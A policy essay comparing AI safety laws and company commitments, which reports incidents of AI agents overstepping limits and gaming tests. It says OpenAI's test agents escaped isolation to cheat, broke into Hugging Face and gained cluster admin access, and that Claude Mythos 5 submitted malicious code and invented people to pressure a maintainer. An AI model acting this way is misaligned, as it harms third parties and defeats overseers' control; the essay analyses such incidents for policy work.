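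Anthropic may already have responded this way. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic follows this framework without learning much about whether it follows its more demanding voluntary policy.

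OpenAI also keeps a voluntary framework and a legal one, but its legal one includes at least one promise that the voluntary one lacks, on loss of control. The contents page of the legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists the four risks that the EU code tells signatories to assess: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's alleged breach over loss of control is possible only because it made that extra promise. A required minimum can evidently add promises, even while penalties discourage companies from going beyond it.

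### Four proposals for federal law

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go beyond company frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described, but none of the four is law.

| Proposal | Stage governed | Access for evaluators | Power to block |
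|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal use, release and the pace of development, with liability for later harm | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Development and release | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
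| Anthropic's leaked bill | Mainly development | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The power to block a release matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under MONITOR, the developer has to win approval, so doubt delays the release, whereas under Anthropic's bill the government has to persuade a court, so doubt favours the developer. Tests for biological weapons have often given ambiguous results, and the two bills could then lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

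SAFE goes furthest in regulating development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a stated amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also legally require companies to give evaluators access, which Anthropic gives METR voluntarily. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall about fifteenfold in that time.

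### Cost, capture, secrecy and the states

Critics of these laws object first to the cost. When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. The revenue threshold answers much of the cost objection, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford to write a framework and report incidents. Licensing would cost more, because a developer could lose weeks of sales while it waits for approval. That loss may be justified for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, but it is a good reason to require licenses for only a small number of models.

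A more serious worry is capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face intrusion. The request may be sincere, but a stronger law could still burden smaller rivals. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

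That adviser, Dean Ball, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for officials to write good standards. Gallagher accepts the point but doesn't think companies should write the standards instead. She points to accounting, where an independent expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Such a board would still have to hire people who understand frontier models, so it would need strict rules on people moving between the board and the companies.

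SB 53 also exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers, and staff are more likely to report if the public can't identify them. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries. The state could safely add the number and dates of each company's reports, so that outsiders could notice if a company never files any.

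The last dispute is over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Fifty incompatible sets of state rules would waste effort, but so far New York has rewritten its law to resemble California's, and its regulator may accept federal rules in place of the state's own for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

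Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version, like MONITOR and SAFE, leaves stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's bill would override some of them, though the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Overriding state law is easier to defend once a federal law of similar strength is in force. Until then, it would leave developers bound by fewer enforceable promises than they are now.

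## Which kind of commitment reduces catastrophic risk?

A safety commitment can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes effect before the harm does, whether or not a court could enforce it. Only commitments about development can take effect early enough to stop a developer from losing control of a model during training or internal use. They also provide most of the protection against theft of the model's weights. A state or the developer itself may also misuse a model, and limits on use matter most when the danger comes from a government. Preventing outsiders from using a model for a biological attack or a cyberattack requires both kinds of commitment.

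### Loss of control before release

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was mainly the work of an internal OpenAI model that no customer could use. Usage policies, identity checks and account bans could not have prevented it, because they apply only to customers.

OpenAI was giving several models a hard cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but OpenAI says they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, largely to cheat. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved. While looking for solutions elsewhere, some agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

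OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the people leading that response did not understand what the first team had seen, and testing resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eight days later.

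Better monitoring could probably have given OpenAI time to prevent the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It had built effective safeguards for its customers but had not applied them to its own test. However, evaluators sometimes have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and safety then depends heavily on how well they have isolated the model.

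The problem also began before the test, during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents in that run probed their computing environment more and more often, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

A pause commitment tied to capability thresholds might not have helped prevent the break-in. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the "Critical" rating that requires stronger safeguards during development, and the internal model was of similar scale. OpenAI paused some training only after the break-in.

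Another failure that month involved a model that an outside tester was already using. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those ordinary customers get. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

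Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

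The rates of 21% and 3% come from a single task, so they are poor guides to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. AISI also made mistakes in the set-up, and in some runs the instructions wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

A stricter usage policy would have made no difference, because AISI had permission to remove the filters. AISI could have prevented the attack by limiting internet access and watching the runs live, and it has since adopted both measures. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

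Safety training was the only safeguard still in place, and it was not enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar results. Other tests also went wrong that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. A developer's promise to train its models to behave well is therefore not enough on its own.

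### Theft of the weights

Limits on use don't bind someone who steals the model, so the developer has to keep the weights secure or not train a model that it can't yet protect. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, judges in *How to pace the US frontier* that American companies are far from secure against states. If so, when a company races to build a stronger model, a rival government may steal it.

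There is little direct evidence on how well security promises work. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company that knows of no theft may have good security or poor detection. Threats can also come from inside a company. The Hugging Face investigation found that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters before anyone stopped them.

A thief can also choose the easiest target. Suppose that four companies have comparable models and that each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

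1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If one company halves its own risk, the overall risk falls only to 54%, compared with 34% if all four do. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a security standard for every leading developer would reduce risk much more than excellent security at one company.

Limits on use can help prevent distillation, a slower kind of copying in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, collected through customer accounts. Anthropic argues that distillation and evasion of export controls on chips have kept Chinese developers close behind American ones, and that stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the companies copying its models also compete with it. Still, an identity check or a ban on resellers can evidently protect a model's abilities from copying as well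 as prevent misuse.

### Misuse by outsiders

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents with software designed for security testing.

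The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers were therefore at least sometimes getting around the limits that developers place on use.

The limits may still be useful. Some attackers may have settled for a weaker open model because a stronger one refused to help or because its developer closed their accounts. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, effective limits keep new abilities away from most attackers for about that long. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners were meant to do with Mythos Preview.

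So far the danger comes more from volume than from new methods. The NCSC said attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that people can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an unprecedented scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Ordinary security work would stop many such attacks whichever model the attacker used. It may not be enough for long, since the agency reported a sharp rise in AI's offensive capability on 1 December (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

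Safeguards on a hosted model have to withstand people who keep trying. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of the requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a chance of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. A persistent attacker may also find a method that works every time. Refusals are therefore more useful when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

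Biological misuse is harder to measure, because someone who fails to grow a pathogen leaves no victim to report it. Researchers try to measure uplift, the ability a model gives people beyond what they could get from other sources. By February 2026, Anthropic's quick tests and long laboratory trial had not settled how large this uplift was.

Anthropic's failure to filter its contractors' conversations provides some evidence about how often people attempt misuse. The company searched those conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if the search missed nothing, zero cases among the roughly 50,000 people with access is statistically consistent with a rate of up to about one in 17,000, or 6,000 people in a service with 100 million users. The true number is not zero, because Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included some attempts.

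Limits on use have more time to work against biological attacks than against hacking. A biological attack takes weeks or months of laboratory work, which gives the AI provider more chances to notice. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen orders. None of this stops someone from consulting an open-weight model in private, though the model will be less helpful if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data.

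### Misuse by a state or by the developer

Even if a company tests a model thoroughly, guards its weights and keeps it under control, a government can still use it for repression. Commitments about how AI is built do little to prevent this, except where the developer trains the model to refuse certain orders. The main protection is a contract or law that limits how the model can be used.

The evidence that usage limits work is mixed. Microsoft, in its dispute with Unit 8200, and Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, refused to contribute to uses they objected to, but outsiders cannot tell whether those uses went ahead without them. The state would have fewer ways around a limit if every supplier held the same one or the law imposed it.

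A usage policy does not protect against misuse by the company that wrote it. Executives with sole access to a much stronger model could use it to gain money, political influence or control over rivals, without needing a customer account. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers could notice this, particularly if the company kept logs that its executives couldn't alter.

One of AI Futures Project's proposals would also reduce the temptation. It would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects companies would then usually release a model publicly before using it to build the next one, so they would have less chance to benefit from a secret lead.

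A state can misuse rules on development. AI Futures Project warns that a regulator who judges each company's overall risk could punish a company the government dislikes, and that bias would be hard to prove. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. A rule that every company must devote the same share of its computing to a given purpose leaves less room for favouritism.

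### Should the law regulate uses and leave models alone?

This question was central to the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, the broader predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to write safety plans, secure the models and be able to shut them down. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, argued that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't foresee every product that will use it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting, among other things, that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

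Supporters of this view also argue that rules on models burden researchers who have harmed nobody, and that the size of a training run is a poor measure of danger. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most Claude models released in 2026, which strengthens the argument about size.

| Route | Rules on use alone | Rules on development alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control before release | No customer to regulate | Isolation, monitoring and a duty to stop can act in time |
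| Theft of weights | A thief ignores them, though they can slow distillation | Security, or a delay until security is good enough |
| Misuse by outsiders | Useful for hosted models, very weak for open weights | Can stop dangerous weights from being published, but not recall them |
| Misuse by a state | The main protection, if the state does not exempt itself | Little effect |
| Misuse by the developer | Apply only if they cover the company's own work | Logs, evaluators and limits on internal access |

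Defenders of the motor analogy could reply that OpenAI's cybersecurity test was itself a use, and that breaking into another company's computers is already illegal. But a law on uses that covered internal tests would have to require developers to isolate and monitor unreleased models, which would make it much like a law on development. Criminal law is a poor substitute because it generally punishes people who meant to do wrong, and no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

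The analogy also fails for theft and loss of control because a motor does nothing until someone installs it, whereas OpenAI's agents caused harm before the company had a product to sell. Rules on use work much better for harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring or police surveillance, since the same model could be acceptable in one office and not in another.

### Are limits on development enough?

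Some people argue that limits on use are a distraction. In their view, if a model is dangerous enough, someone will steal, misuse or lose control of it, so the only reliable protection is not to build it. This argument is strong for models that could escape human control, because nobody could recall one that had escaped. It is much weaker when applied to governments and to models that already exist.

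A government can analyse intercepted phone calls with existing models. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, the Pentagon and its suppliers would still have to decide what those models may do. Attackers would also keep the open models they have downloaded, which contributed to the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported.

Limits on development could increase use. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they must publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The strictest version of the proposal, which amounts to a pause, would devote all computing to customers. Companies would have a strong reason to sell more access to their existing models, and their filters and identity checks would have to cover more use.

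### What other developers undo

The different considerations fit into a simple product. It is an organising device and not a measurement, because nobody knows the true values. For a given promise, the share of all catastrophic risk that it removes is roughly

*s* × *k* × *e* × *u*.

Here *s* is the share of the risk that comes through the route in question, *k* is the chance the promise is kept, *e* is the share of that route's risk the promise would remove if kept, and *u* is the share of the benefit that other developers do not undo.

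Suppose that loss of control accounts for 40% of catastrophic risk. A commitment to pause might remove 80% of that risk if kept, but have only a 20% chance of being kept, with rivals undoing half the benefit. On average, it would then remove 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 3%, of all catastrophic risk. A commitment to monitor internal agents might remove only 30% of loss-of-control risk, but have a 90% chance of being kept, with rivals undoing a fifth of the benefit. It would remove nearly 9% of all catastrophic risk. If the pause had a 60% chance of being kept, it would remove slightly more risk than monitoring. The factors also affect one another, because the more a developer gives up to keep a commitment, the harder it is to keep and the more it helps rivals.

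Safety commitments that barely slow a company lose little of their benefit to displacement by competitors, unlike a long halt by one company. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect that race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Skipping a model card or a test would hardly decide which country leads.

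Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example from Anthropic's point of view. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

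A promise can also spread to other companies, in which case *u* is greater than one. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is plausible, but the only source is Amodei, who has an interest in the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks this harm outweighs the benefit if the safety practices they copy are still inadequate.

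In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### Is slowing down in one country enough?

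Amodei and AI Futures Project both want the United States to slow frontier development, but they disagree about how much that could improve safety. AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei writes that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

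In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough, although Amodei doesn't say so outright and has also called for coordination with China. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help.

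The length of the American lead therefore matters a great deal. AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and methods. A one-year lead would cover two thirds of the necessary safety research if that research takes 18 months, but only a tenth if it takes ten years. Even the two-year lead Anthropic hopes for would cover only a fifth of a ten-year programme. In the product, Amodei's optimism implies that a short delay has a large effect, *e*, whereas Lifland thinks the effect is small and that *u* falls towards zero once a delay exceeds the lead.

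Amodei describes Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining as very substantial, but Lifland's group modelled it and found that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits. The group found a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research. If the company kept to this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

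Amodei's proposed legislation, which would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, would postpone those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that all these figures are highly uncertain, and they come from a group that already favours a longer slowdown. The ranking is more believable than the estimated lengths of the delays, since a rule that applies to every new model should cause more delay than a single postponement.

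AI Futures Project sees some value in domestic action. In one of its examples, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and at 40% if the United States regulates it while staying ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect the group's position that a domestic slowdown could remove nearly half the risk and still leave far too much. Slowing down at home might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

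An international agreement would leave fewer developers free to undo the benefit than a domestic law would, but it is less likely to happen. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both. To use invented numbers, if a domestic law would remove 45% of the risk and had a 50% chance of passing and working, it would remove about 22% on average. A treaty that would remove 90% but had a 20% chance would remove 18%. Small changes in these odds would make the treaty the better option, so much of the disagreement is about what the Chinese and US governments would accept.

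The two approaches are compatible. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. That fallback is fairly close to what Amodei already recommends. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, which would be useful whether the slowdown lasted months or years.
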